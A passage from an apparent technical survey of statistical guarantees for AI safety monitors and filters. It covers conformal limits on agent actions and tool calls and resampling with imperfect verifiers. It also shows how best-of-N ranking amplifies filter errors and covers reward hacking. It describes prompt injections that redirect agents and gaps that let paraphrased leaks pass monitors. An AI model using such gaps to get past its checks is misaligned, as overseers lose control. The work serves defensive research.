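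This monitor can have a guaranteed limit on the share of safe conversations it flags and another on the share of unsafe conversations it misses. Neither limit depends on how common harm is. Suppose the monitor misses at most 10% of unsafe conversations. If 5% of all conversations are unsafe, at most 0.5% of all conversations are both unsafe and undetected. If attackers raise the unsafe share to 50%, that maximum rises to 5%, but the 10% limit still holds as long as the unsafe conversations resemble those used for calibration. A limit on harm per prompt would probably fail under the same attack. The drawback is that the maker needs labelled examples of harm, at least 99 of them for a limit of 1%.

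Schirmer and colleagues tested the limit on missed detections only in mathematics, where it held. Strict limits caused many false alarms, and more for Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, than for a Mistral model that solved 26%. They also tried replacing the external verifier with the Mistral model's token probabilities, which require no extra computation. With false alarms limited to 30%, the verifier caught more than 90% of the wrong solutions, while the token probabilities caught about half.

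A detection counts as a success even if it comes late. When the monitor caught a wrong solution, it did so about halfway through the solution on average. In a live conversation, the user may have read the harmful part by then. A limit on missed detections therefore doesn't limit exposure to harm unless the system holds back text until the monitor has checked it.

### Filtering an agent's actions

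An AI agent carries out tasks by acting on a phone or computer, so its filter has to check actions before they happen. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents such a filter for agents that operate phone apps. When the agent proposes a tap, a swipe or some text, a model called the Guardian scores the action's risk, given the current screen and the user's request. If the score is at or below a calibrated threshold, the phone executes the action. Otherwise, a second model decides whether to abort, ask the user for confirmation or send the agent back to reconsider.

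The system scores the action as well as the screen because "Cancel" and "Confirm transfer" can appear side by side. It also fixes the user's goal at the start and treats all text on the screen as evidence, never as instructions. This protects against prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material the agent will read. At the same threshold of 0.7, fixing the goal reduced harmful executed actions from 5.6% to 1.3% of steps.

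Feng and colleagues set the threshold by conformal risk control, with a loss of 1 when an action is harmful and the phone executes it. The bound therefore applies to the average loss over all proposed steps, including those the filter blocks. They describe it as a limit on the share of executed actions that are harmful, but that share is larger whenever the filter blocks anything. On 150 tasks designed to involve harm, 4.37% of all steps were harmful and executed, while 5.34% of the executed steps were harmful, so a 5% limit would hold over all steps but not over executed steps alone.

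These tasks came from a different source than the calibration data, so they test how well the filter transfers, not whether the guarantee holds. On 1,075 held-out steps with a 5% limit, the calibrated system executed 90% of the steps, and 2.4% of all steps were both harmful and executed. In another comparison at the same threshold, the reported rate was 5.7%. One result slightly above the limit doesn't contradict a guarantee that holds on average, especially since the sampling error here is about 0.7 percentage points.

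The correction for judge error applies here too. For the 150 harmful tasks, a language model decided which actions were harmful, and for two of the three kinds of harm it was instructed to answer "no" when the evidence was insufficient. That avoids false alarms but lowers c. Feng and colleagues checked this judge against human labels and report high agreement, but few steps are harmful, so agreement over all steps can be high even if the judge misses many of the harmful ones.

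### Separate limits for the parts of a tool call

Agents often act through tool calls, which are structured commands with named fields. For example, a command to send an email has fields for the recipient, the body and sometimes attachments. A web page that the agent has read may properly influence the body, but it should never determine the recipient. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single risk limit for the whole call protects the recipient field poorly.

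They sort fields by role, such as target (a recipient or account), credential, command and content. A violation occurs when untrusted text changes a field against the user's intent and the filter allows it. A limit on the overall violation rate can hide a high rate in a role with few fields. Targets made up about 12% of fields in their data, so an overall limit of 1% allows about 8% of targets to be hijacked if there are no violations in other roles.

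A filter calibrated only on total violations can't avoid this, because the same total could come entirely from email bodies or entirely from recipients. To guarantee a 1% limit for targets, it would have to keep the total below 0.12%, even if nobody attacked a recipient. Rahman and colleagues therefore apply conformal risk control to each role separately, with its own threshold and limit. Each field's score compares the field's similarity to the untrusted text with its similarity to the user's request. If the score is too high, the system restores a trusted value or, if it has none, abstains or asks for help.

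They replayed recorded runs of six language models on AgentDojo to estimate how many tasks would still have succeeded. In this benchmark, agents do office and banking tasks while encountering planted instructions meant to redirect them.

| Filter | Attacks that succeed | Tasks completed if the system rejects flagged calls | Tasks completed if it restores trusted values | Harmless fields blocked or changed |
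|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 35.1% | 35.1% | 0% |
| One limit for the whole call | 6.0% | 27.4% | 35.0% | 16.4% |
| One limit per role | 0.0% | 9.9% | 25.2% | 30.6% |

The comparison is uneven because the limit was 10% for the whole call but only 1% or 2% for targets. The original problem is clearer on InjecAgent, a second benchmark. With an overall limit of 10%, the filter kept violations to 2.9% of all fields but let through every attacked target.

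Each bound applies to an average over all fields with the same role, including fields nobody attacked. In the benchmarks, attackers tried to change 85% to 94% of targets. If they tried to change only one in 200, a 1% limit would hold even if every attack succeeded. Rahman and colleagues therefore also describe a version calibrated only on attacked fields, which limits the success rate of attacks however rare they are.

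Rare roles are hard to certify because a 1% limit needs at least 99 calibration fields. The credential role had between 0 and 22, so Rahman and colleagues combined it with targets and commands. The tests found no credential violations, but the guarantee covers only the combined group and would permit a much higher violation rate for credentials alone. The guarantee also doesn't cover the agent's choice of tool or the order of its calls.

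### Harm from a combination of allowed steps

Suppose an agent reads a private certificate, copies a line from it into a note and later emails the note to someone outside the company. A filter that checks each action separately may allow all three, even though together they leak private data. *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) calibrates a filter on episodes, which are complete runs of an agent on a task.

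Their system keeps a ledger of five kinds of harmful event, such as a private data leak or an unauthorised payment. Before each action, a scorer adds up fixed weights for warning signs. The largest weight, 0.52, applies when private data has a traceable path to an outgoing action. If the total exceeds a threshold, the agent stops and hands over to a person or a sandbox, an isolated environment where its actions do no damage. The loss for the episode is 1 if any harmful event occurred before the stop, and 0 otherwise.

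A looser threshold lets the agent continue for longer, and events stay in the ledger once recorded, so loosening the threshold can never reduce the loss. Conformal risk control therefore applies. Its bound holds on average over calibration sets and future episodes, and the actions within an episode can depend on one another in any way.

A limit on harmful steps can permit many more harmful episodes than the same percentage limit on episodes. In 1,000 episodes of 20 steps each, a 1% limit on steps permits 200 harmful steps, which could occur in 200 different episodes, while a 1% limit on episodes permits ten harmful episodes. Yu and colleagues tested a filter that limited the harmful share of each episode's executed steps to 5% on average. With Qwen2.5-14B on AgentDojo, the average share was 2.7%, but 13.3% of episodes contained harm, the same percentage as with no filter. The filter's input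 was also limited to the current action, so the choice of unit may not explain the whole failure.

With a 5% limit on harmful episodes, G-CARB reduced their share from 13.3% to 3.5% by stopping about half of all episodes. With Qwen3-14B, it reduced the share from 22.5% to 4.1% by stopping about 99% of all episodes. These figures are averages over 200 random splits of each model's 984 recorded episodes into calibration and test halves.

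The "G" stands for a graph that links records through shared identifiers or copied text. The scorer receives only the records on a path from private data to the proposed action. If no such path exists, it receives the records that led to the action. On AgentDojo, this worked no better than giving the scorer the same number of randomly chosen records. With random records and the 5% limit, the Qwen2.5 agent completed 17% of episodes on its own, compared with 44% without a filter.

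The graph did help in a constructed test with 80 leaks and 240 similar but harmless episodes. All the filters stopped every leak. The graph version stopped none of the harmless episodes, whereas the scorer stopped a third of them when given the full history and two thirds when given random records.

These links depend on exact matches. When Yu and colleagues hid both the identifiers and the copied text from the filter in another constructed test, it missed every leak. They knew which episodes contained leaks because of how the test was designed. But on AgentDojo, the ledger also detects leaked private data by exact matches, so a paraphrased leak could pass the filter and never count as harm.

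## What is gained by resampling until a verifier accepts?

When a verifier rejects an answer, the system can refuse or draw another answer from the same model and check that one. Rejection sampling keeps drawing until an answer passes. Users get far fewer refusals, but if the verifier makes mistakes, every extra draw is another chance for an unsafe answer to be accepted.

### The distribution of accepted answers

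Let Z be the acceptance rate on a prompt x, the probability that a single draw passes. The system returns a passing answer y on the kth draw if the first k − 1 draws fail and the next one is y. The probability of this is (1 − Z)^(k−1) p(y|x). Summing over all k gives

p(y|x)/Z

for every answer that passes, and zero for the rest. This is the model's own distribution conditioned on acceptance, so the passing answers keep their relative probabilities. The average number of draws is 1/Z, or 20 if one answer in 20 passes.

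Resampling until a verifier accepts gives the model's original distribution conditioned on passing. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, point out that, of all distributions with only passing answers, this one is closest to the original. They measure closeness by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. A system that always repeats the same approved sentence would also never release a failing answer, but its distribution would generally be further from the original. Fine-tuning alone can't produce the conditioned distribution, because it never lowers a token's probability to exactly zero. Blocking a forbidden word wherever it comes up removes it, but also changes the relative probabilities of the remaining answers. Kim and colleagues prove that for some models and checks, no efficient token-by-token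 model has the conditioned distribution. The proof assumes that P ≠ NP, the standard conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check.

Resampling becomes expensive when few answers pass. Kim and colleagues therefore train a second model to write passing answers more often, and apply rejection sampling to that model. If D is the KL divergence between the conditioned distribution and the second model, then

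D = (divergence between the conditioned distribution and the released answers) + ln(average number of draws).

Neither term can be negative, so training that lowers D limits both the distortion and the average number of draws per answer. When D is 0.69, that average is at most two.

The ratio bound, here with c = 1/Z, also limits harms the verifier doesn't check for, but only weakly. Suppose 1% of the programs a model writes pass a set of tests, and 0.1% contain a security flaw that the tests ignore. If all the flawed programs pass, 10% of the released programs have the flaw. Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, consider a maker who limits how far the released answers may depart from the model's original distribution. Plain resampling breaks such a limit if it is strict. Their alternative respects it, but only by sometimes releasing an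 answer the verifier rejected.

### Verifiers that accept no wrong answers

A proof checker is a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) classes it as an oracle verifier, one that never accepts a wrong answer. If a model writes proofs until the checker accepts one, every released proof is valid, however unreliable the model. This guarantee applies to each output and comes from the checker, not from statistics. If the checker sometimes rejects valid proofs, for instance because it runs out of time, the guarantee still holds, but the model needs more attempts.

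*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) emphasises that the guarantee is relative to the formal statement and the checker's code. If someone mistranslates a theorem into the formal language, the checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Most kinds of harm have no formal statement to check, so the verifiers used for them make mistakes.

### What an imperfect verifier lets through

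For a given prompt, let u be the probability that a drawn answer is unsafe, f the probability that the verifier accepts an unsafe answer, and t the probability that it accepts a safe one. A single draw produces an accepted unsafe answer with probability uf and an accepted safe one with probability (1 − u)t. The unsafe share of accepted answers is therefore

uf/(uf + (1 − u)t).

The number of tries doesn't appear in this formula because each draw is independent of the earlier ones. More tries make the system more likely to answer, but they don't change the probability that an accepted answer is safe.

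Suppose a verifier accepts 10% of unsafe answers (f = 10%) and 95% of safe ones (t = 95%). Resampling until it accepts reduces the share of unsafe answers from 5% to 0.55% on one prompt, and from 90% to 49% on a prompt where the model is usually unsafe.

| Tries before abstaining | u = 5%: unsafe output | u = 5%: no output | u = 90%: unsafe output | u = 90%: no output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50% | 9.3% | 9% | 82% |
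| 3 | 0.55% | 0.1% | 22% | 54% |
| 10 | 0.55% | almost 0% | 42% | 13% |
| No limit | 0.55% | 0% | 49% | 0% |

On the first prompt, retrying removes nearly all refusals and adds almost no risk. On the second, a system that tries once and then abstains gives an unsafe output 9% of the time, compared with 49% for one that retries without limit. Retrying also raises the chance of a safe output from 9.5% to 51%. It may therefore be worthwhile if an unsafe output is only slightly worse than no output, but abstaining is clearly better for dangerous advice.

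*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) writes the formula in terms of odds. Acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is safe by t/f, which is 9.5 here. On the second prompt, this raises the odds from 1:9 to slightly better than even. A second verifier whose mistakes are independent of the first's would multiply the odds by 9.5 again, reducing the unsafe share to 9%, and a third would reduce it to 1%.

With a single verifier, f would have to fall to about 0.11% for a 1% unsafe share on the second prompt. By the 3/n rule, showing that f is this low requires testing the verifier on about 2,800 unsafe answers and having it reject every one. On the first prompt, f could be as high as 18% for the same unsafe share.

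*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) and *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) present methods that limit f while a system is in use. Both back up cheap verifiers with an expensive one that checks some of the answers, chosen partly at random. The second paper proves that, with high probability, each cheap verifier's rates of false acceptance and false rejection exceed their targets by at most a stated margin. Such a bound alone doesn't limit the unsafe share, which also depends on u.

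### Why retrying is worse on a mixture of prompts

The formula applies to one prompt at a time. Suppose 90% of a chatbot's prompts are like the first one above and 10% are like the second, so that 13.5% of all draws are unsafe. For this rate, the formula gives an unsafe share of 1.6%, which is correct if the chatbot tries once and abstains when the answer fails the filter. If it instead retries until an answer passes, 5.4% of its answers are unsafe, because it eventually answers all the dangerous prompts, most of which it would have declined after a single try. A maker who tests a filter with a single try therefore cannot rely on the measured rate after adding retries.

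*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) describes a related problem in training data. When developers train a model on accepted solutions, a large sampling budget lets through solutions that pass so rarely that a small budget would have filtered them out.

Stroebl and colleagues measured the effect in 2024 on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks. They accepted any program that passed a task's original tests, and counted it as correct if it also passed a much larger hidden set. The share of accepted programs that were wrong was larger for weaker models. This share sets a ceiling on accuracy that resampling cannot raise. For several weaker models, the ceiling was below the accuracy of GPT-4o, then a leading model, on a single try.

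They also gave a system one point for each correct program, subtracted points for each wrong one and gave none for abstaining. With a four-point penalty, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in the main comparison, even though the score did not penalize computation. With a large enough penalty, the best number of attempts was zero.

Their model of Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval shows why. It treats 58% of tasks as easy and 42% as hard, and assumes that Llama's programs are correct 87% of the time on easy tasks and 13% of the time on hard ones. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones, so 4% of accepted programs are wrong on easy tasks and 63% on hard ones. The first attempt produces an accepted correct program on 56% of tasks and an accepted wrong one on 11%. After two rejections, the task has a 97% chance of being hard, and the third attempt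 is more likely to produce an accepted wrong program (21%) than a correct one (15%). If accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, the system should stop after two attempts.

The models are old, but the ceiling depends only on u, f and t. A better model or better tests can raise it.

### Measuring the verifier's mistakes

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) measured these rates for several kinds of verifier. On the MATH-500 set of mathematics problems, a randomly chosen language-model judge accepted 93% of the correct answers from Llama-3.1-70B, but also 51% of the wrong ones. Acceptance therefore multiplied the odds that an answer was correct by only 1.8.

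Asking more judges hardly helped, because their mistakes were far from independent. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. If each judge had accepted wrong answers independently at the average rate, only about 15% would have been accepted by that many. A majority vote over nine calls to randomly chosen judges raised the acceptance rate of correct answers (t) to 95.5% and of wrong ones (f) to 53.4%. Iyengar proves that, for a given task, extra calls lower the ceiling exactly when they increase f by a larger factor than t, which happened here in the pooled figures. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, however, nine calls reduced f by a quarter and raised t by 7%. With 64 candidate answers per question, the system then submitted a correct answer 4.8 percentage points more often.

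*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes repeating a check on one answer from drawing new answers. If a check is sound but noisy, a majority vote over independent runs of the check can make it more reliable. But if a learned judge keeps approving the same answer, that doesn't show that the judge is sound.

The rate f also depends on which model wrote the answers. Iyengar found that the original HumanEval tests accepted 1.5% of wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Wrong programs from a strong model are probably closer to being right. This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' finding, because a strong model writes fewer wrong programs. If 90% of the weak model's programs and 10% of the strong model's are wrong, and every correct program passes, then 12% of the weak model's accepted programs are wrong, compared with 3%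 of the strong model's.

For verifiers that give a score, changing the threshold can remove the difference in how many wrong answers they accept from different generators. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 such verifiers accepted more wrong answers from the larger of two Llama models. After Iyengar reset the thresholds so that 90% of each Llama model's correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did. A developer who replaces the generator therefore has to measure the verifier again.

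A stricter threshold usually lowers both t and f, and the ROC curve traces the two rates as the threshold changes. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies how the curve's shape affects resampling. The version published in 2026 proves that the curve determines the accuracy on each question, and that results with little computation generally can't predict results with much more. Very strict thresholds use the part of the curve where almost nothing passes, and a small test provides little data there.

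Filtering also has computational limits. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves that, in general, no efficient filter weaker than the model it guards can catch all harmful prompts or outputs.

### Dividing a budget between draws and checks

Iyengar's program, SPLIT, sets how many answers to draw, which models to draw them from, and how often or how strictly to check them. It estimates the difficulty of the tasks and the verifier's error rates from a small labelled sample. On new tasks, its choices came within 0.8 percentage points of the best available in hindsight, whereas every fixed rule, such as always using the strongest model, fell at least 2.5 points short of that best in at least one setting.

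SPLIT maximises the share of tasks with a correct answer, so it treats a wrong answer and an abstention as equally bad. In a test on SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix real software bugs, filtering a single attempt lowered the share of bugs fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct fixes. SPLIT therefore uses no verifier when it has only one attempt, which is a bad choice if a wrong fix can do damage. Extra attempts never hurt by this measure, but Stroebl and colleagues found that they soon do once wrong answers are penalised.

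The same problem affects how SPLIT reuses savings. A version that stopped at the first accepted program on each task used 5% to 25% less compute, and using the savings on unsolved tasks raised success by 0.56 points. The tests in that experiment rarely accepted wrong programs, but with a weaker verifier, the extra draws would go to the tasks where an accepted answer is most likely to be wrong. Giving up on those tasks is safer and also saves compute, since *Give Up to Get More* (2026) reports that inputs with lower pass rates produce longer outputs.

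### Checking unfinished answers

A process verifier checks a partial answer and estimates whether the model can still complete it acceptably. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li et al., 2025) shows how much work this can save. Suppose a model writes 20 binary digits at random and the only acceptable answer is 20 zeros. On average, the model must generate about 21 million digits if the verifier checks only complete answers, but only 40 if a perfect process verifier checks each digit.

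However, as with C-SafeGen's claim-by-claim filter, the accepted answers no longer follow the conditioned distribution. For example, if three random bits must include at least one zero, resampling whole strings returns the seven acceptable strings equally often, but checking token by token returns 110 twice as often as any other string.

Process verifiers are also imperfect in practice. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) proves that small errors can build up over a long answer. In its example, a model writes the letters *a*, *b* and *c* at random, and an answer is acceptable if it has no *c*. The verifier is correct except that it overrates every partial answer ending in *a*, say by 10%. The system then picks *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. Every answer is still acceptable, but after 100 letters, the string of all *a*'s is about 105 times as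 probable as it should be. The ratio bound with c = 1/Z therefore no longer holds.

Botta and colleagues use a method that backtracks when the verifier rejects a partial answer. The program erases the last few tokens, replaces them with the model's most probable ones and continues. They tested it on a small model that completes strings of brackets, using prompts the model often failed on. With up to four backtracks of six tokens each, accuracy rose from 33% to 92%. When CodeLlama wrote test cases for a Python function, the share that was correct and distinct rose from 66% to 71%, though the lower figure has a standard error of 4 points.

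This method has no guarantee about the resulting distribution. VGB, a method from Rohatgi and colleagues, does have one because it backtracks at random with carefully chosen probabilities. At each step, the program stays where it is, adds a token or erases the last one. The weight for adding a token is its probability under the model times the verifier's score for the longer answer. The weight for erasing is the verifier's score for the current answer. If the verifier overrates a partial answer, the program is more likely to reach it but also more likely to erase its last token, and the two effects cancel.

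If every score is within a constant factor of the truth and the check on complete answers is exact, VGB's complete answers provably follow the conditioned distribution as closely as desired. The number of steps grows roughly with the cube of the answer's length, whereas resampling whole answers can take exponentially many. Cubic growth can still mean many steps, since the cube of a 100-token length is a million. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) has since shown that VGB is a special case of a more general process that can return to earlier states.

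In experiments, Rohatgi and colleagues stopped VGB at the first complete answer, which is faster but may distort the distribution. On the three-letter task, VGB was closer to the conditioned distribution than token-by-token checking, and its advantage grew with length. When a small Qwen model wrote Python test cases, VGB matched the correct distribution of test lengths more closely, but not that of test types. VGB generally needed more computation.

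A process verifier can also steer a model towards wrong answers. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) gives an example in which the most common answer among plain samples was correct, but a poorly matched verifier favoured a mistaken line of reasoning, so the guided system answered wrongly. VGB can correct such guidance only if the final check is exact. If that check is a learned estimate, Rohatgi and colleagues prove only that most good answers don't become too rare, which puts no useful limit on how often bad ones appear. With a fixed but imperfect final check, even a perfect sampler draws from the distribution conditioned on passing that check, so the unsafe share is still uf/(uf + (1 − u)t).

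## What happens when the highest-scoring of N filtered outputs is chosen?

Resampling returns the first answer that the filter accepts, even if it is dull or unhelpful. To get a better one, developers often draw N answers, discard those the filter rejects and return the one with the highest score from a reward model, a model trained to predict which answers people prefer. Every remaining candidate has passed the filter, but ranking favours extreme answers, and these may include answers that the filter wrongly accepted.

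### The factor N

Without a filter, best-of-N satisfies the ratio bound with c = N, since at least one of N draws produces an answer y with probability 1 − (1 − p(y))^N, which is at most N·p(y). The same argument applies to the unsafe set as a whole:

risk of best-of-N ≤ 1 − (1 − p(U))^N ≤ N·p(U).

The first inequality becomes an equality if every unsafe answer outscores every safe one, because a single unsafe draw is then enough for an unsafe answer to be chosen. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 draws, best-of-100 gives one at most 1% of the time. This bound holds for any reward model, even one designed by an attacker.

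To certify a 1% limit for best-of-100 in this way, the maker has to show that the model's own risk is at most 0.01%, which takes 30,000 clean draws. Running the finished system 300 times also takes 30,000 draws, but people have to label only the 300 answers it returns. The 300 labels cover only the reward model and the N the maker used, whereas the 30,000 labels cover every reward model and every N up to 100.

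The exact probabilities depend on how the answers rank. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive them for the case where no two answers have the same score. Let F(y) be the probability that a draw scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. Best-of-N returns y when all N draws score no higher than y but not all of them score lower, which has probability

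F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N.

Best-of-N returns an improbable answer with about N·u^(N−1) times its original probability, where u is the share of all draws that score below it. With N = 100, an answer at the 90th percentile becomes about 340 times less likely, one at the 99th becomes 37 times as likely, and one at the very top becomes 100 times as likely. Best-of-N can therefore remove nearly all harmful answers or make them almost N times as common, depending on where they rank.

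### Why a small divergence is weak comfort

Developers often measure how far a method departs from the original model by KL divergence. For best-of-N, the factor N·u^(N−1) leads to a simple formula. The divergence is the average of the factor's logarithm over the answers the system returns. The average of ln u over those answers is −1/N, so the result is

ln N − (N − 1)/N.

Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula is only an upper bound on the divergence, though many papers had treated it as exact. If a model has just two answers, each with probability one half, the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as N grows. The formula is nearly exact when no answer is likely to come up twice among the N draws, as is usual for long texts.

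At N = 100, the bound is 3.6 nats, the unit of divergence for natural logarithms. The divergence is an average over answers, so rare answers contribute little to it. If we distinguish only between safe and unsafe answers, raising the risk of an unsafe answer from 0.01% to 1% produces a divergence of 0.036 nats, so a developer who watches the total divergence could easily miss this hundredfold increase.

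The divergence bound also permits far more harm than the ratio bound does. A distribution within 3.6 nats of the original model could raise a risk of one in 10,000 to about 47%, whereas the ratio bound limits that risk to 1% under best-of-100. A fine-tuned model with the same measured divergence may have no such limit.

### When more candidates make the answer worse

Suppose a reward model's scores have a mean squared error of ε² on the original model's answers. Best-of-N makes each answer at most N times as likely, so the mean squared error on the answers it returns can be as high as N·ε². With 100 candidates, the root-mean-square error can be ten times as large as on the original model's answers.

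*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) bounds how far best-of-N falls short of a better way of answering. One part of the bound shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, because more draws are more likely to include a good answer. The other part grows in proportion to √N·ε, where ε measures the reward model's error, because more draws also offer more chances to pick an answer that the reward model overrates. The paper constructs cases in which this second loss does grow with N, so the growth isn't just a weakness of the proof.

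The same thing happens at auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, define reward hacking as the point where true quality falls while the reward model's scores keep rising. In one experiment, they used a large reward model as the measure of true quality, trained small ones on its preferences, and selected from 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. With some of the small models, true quality first rose with N and then fell.

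They also state a theorem that true quality has at most one turning point as N grows, for any bounded measure of quality. As worded, this is false. Suppose answers are good if they score in the bottom half or between the 90th and 99th percentiles, and bad otherwise. The share of good answers is then

0.5^N + 0.99^N − 0.9^N,

which falls until N = 3, rises until N = 25 and then falls again. For best-of-N, the theorem does hold if true quality changes direction at most once as the score rises. Without knowing that, a maker who sees harm decline up to some N can't conclude that it will keep declining.

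Ranking candidates also doesn't establish whether any of them is good enough. Most reward models learn from comparisons that show which of two answers is better, but not whether either is acceptable. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, found that false acceptances more than doubled as N rose from 1 to 32. They let annotators reject every answer in a comparison so that their reward model could learn what counts as acceptable. Their system draws small batches, stops once an answer exceeds a calibrated threshold, and can abstain if none does. This version had 70% fewer false acceptances than ordinary best-of-N.

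### How ranking amplifies a filter's mistakes

*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies systems that filter the candidates and then rank the rest. The paper uses "safety hacking" to mean returning an unsafe answer that passed the filter. If the system instead chose at random among the accepted candidates, the unsafe share on a given prompt would be the same for every N, by the formula for accepted outputs. Any change with N on that prompt therefore comes from the ranking.

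Their bounds compare how many safe and unsafe answers score above some level t. For a single draw, let a be the probability that the answer is safe, passes the filter and scores above t. Let b be the same probability for an unsafe answer. The probability of safety hacking is at least

(1 − a)^N − (1 − a − b)^N.

This is the probability that no accepted safe candidate scores above t and at least one accepted unsafe candidate does, in which case the unsafe one wins. Similarly, a safe answer must win if at least one accepted safe candidate scores above t and no accepted unsafe one does. The probability of safety hacking is therefore at most

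1 − (1 − b)^N + (1 − a − b)^N.

Each bound holds for every t, so we can choose the t that makes it tightest. Suppose 1% of draws are unsafe answers that pass the filter and outscore every safe answer. Then a is zero and b is 1%, and the system returns an unsafe answer at least 63% of the time with 100 candidates and at least 99% with 500.

Wachi and colleagues also give a condition under which failure becomes practically certain as N grows. The condition holds if, for some score level t that can rise with N, the expected number of accepted safe answers scoring above t (N·a) approaches zero while the expected number of accepted unsafe ones (N·b) grows without limit. This happens, for example, if the reward model's errors are normally distributed, with a wider spread for accepted unsafe answers than for accepted safe ones.

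Suppose scores are normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 2 for unsafe answers and 1 for safe ones, and only one accepted answer in 1,000 is unsafe. Above a score of 6, unsafe answers outnumber safe ones by more than 1,000 to one. But only about one accepted answer in 740,000 is both unsafe and above 6, so a set of 100 candidates would hardly ever include one.

An example with just two possible answers shows that good average accuracy doesn't prevent the failure. The model gives a safe answer with probability 1 − ε and an unsafe one with probability ε. The filter accepts both, and the reward model scores the unsafe answer slightly higher. The system returns the unsafe answer whenever it is among the candidates, so the probability of failure is

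1 − (1 − ε)^N.

When ε is one in 10,000, the filter's root-mean-square error is at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the reward model's error can be arbitrarily small. Yet the system fails 95% of the time with 30,000 candidates. With 100 candidates it fails 1% of the time, which is almost exactly the bound N·p(U), so that bound can't be improved without knowing something about the reward model. A very small false-acceptance probability still protects a system whose N is far below 1/ε.

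### From 2.3% to 99.96% in a simulation

Wachi and colleagues simulated a case in which 39% of sampled answers are safe and accepted, 1% are unsafe but accepted, and the filter rejects the other 60%. Among the accepted answers, the true reward is 0.8 for safe ones and 0.2 for unsafe ones. The reward model's random errors have a spread of 0.2 for the safe answers and 1.0 for the unsafe ones.

The share of returned answers that were unsafe rose from 2.3% with one candidate, close to the expected 2.5%, to 99.96% with 8,192. Ranking by reward was meant to raise the average true reward but lowered it from 0.79 to 0.20, almost the worst possible result.

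The effect depended on the spread of the errors. When Wachi and colleagues reduced the spread for unsafe answers to 0.6, the unsafe share at 8,192 candidates was 70%. When the spread was 0.2 for both safe and unsafe answers, the unsafe share fell to zero by N = 32 because safe answers had the higher scores. With a good enough reward model, drawing many candidates can therefore compensate for the filter's mistakes.

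### The same filter with two reward models

Wachi and colleagues tested real language models on 714 prompts from three collections of harmful requests. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated 256 answers to each prompt. Llama Guard 3 filtered the answers, a reward model called Beaver ranked those that passed, and a HarmBench classifier was used to label which were unsafe. The researchers then replaced Beaver with another reward model, Skywork, and separately replaced Llama Guard with ShieldGemma.

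| Filter and reward model | Unsafe share, N = 1 | Unsafe share, N = 256 | No safe candidate passed | Unsafe candidate outscored a safe one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Llama Guard, Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |
| ShieldGemma, Beaver | 12.1% | 14.8% | 1.0% | 13.8% |

The last two columns divide the failures at N = 256 into two kinds, with small differences due to rounding. On some prompts, only unsafe candidates passed the filter, so the ranking made no difference. This became less common with more candidates. On the other prompts, a safe candidate was available but an unsafe one scored higher. These failures account for the whole increase with Beaver.

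The comparison between Beaver and Skywork is the most informative part of the test, because both ranked the same candidates after the same filter. Beaver gave more of its highest scores to unsafe answers, while Skywork gave more of its highest scores to safe ones. No one could have predicted from the filter's error rate alone which system would become more dangerous as N grew.

The increases are modest compared with those in the simulation. With ShieldGemma, the unsafe share rose by 2.7 percentage points, with standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3 points for the two shares. However, these shares count only prompts the system answered, and abstentions fell from 14% to 1%. As a share of all prompts, unsafe answers rose from roughly 10% to 15%, partly because the system had more chances to find an answer that passed. All the prompts were harmful requests, so these figures don't describe ordinary use.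 They also depend on the HarmBench classifier, whose mistakes Wachi and colleagues didn't correct for.

### Choosing at random from the top fraction

One way to limit the damage is to avoid always choosing the highest-scoring option. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed one such rule, the quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a system told to make money on the stock market, whose goal doesn't account for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer ranks the possible actions by score, keeps the top fraction q of a reference distribution, and picks among the remaining actions in proportion to their original probabilities.

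A quantilizer makes each action it keeps 1/q times as likely, except any at the boundary, whose probability is multiplied by less than 1/q. Carey (2019) proves in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely. The ratio bound therefore holds with c = 1/q, so choosing from the top 10% (q = 0.1) multiplies the risk by at most ten.

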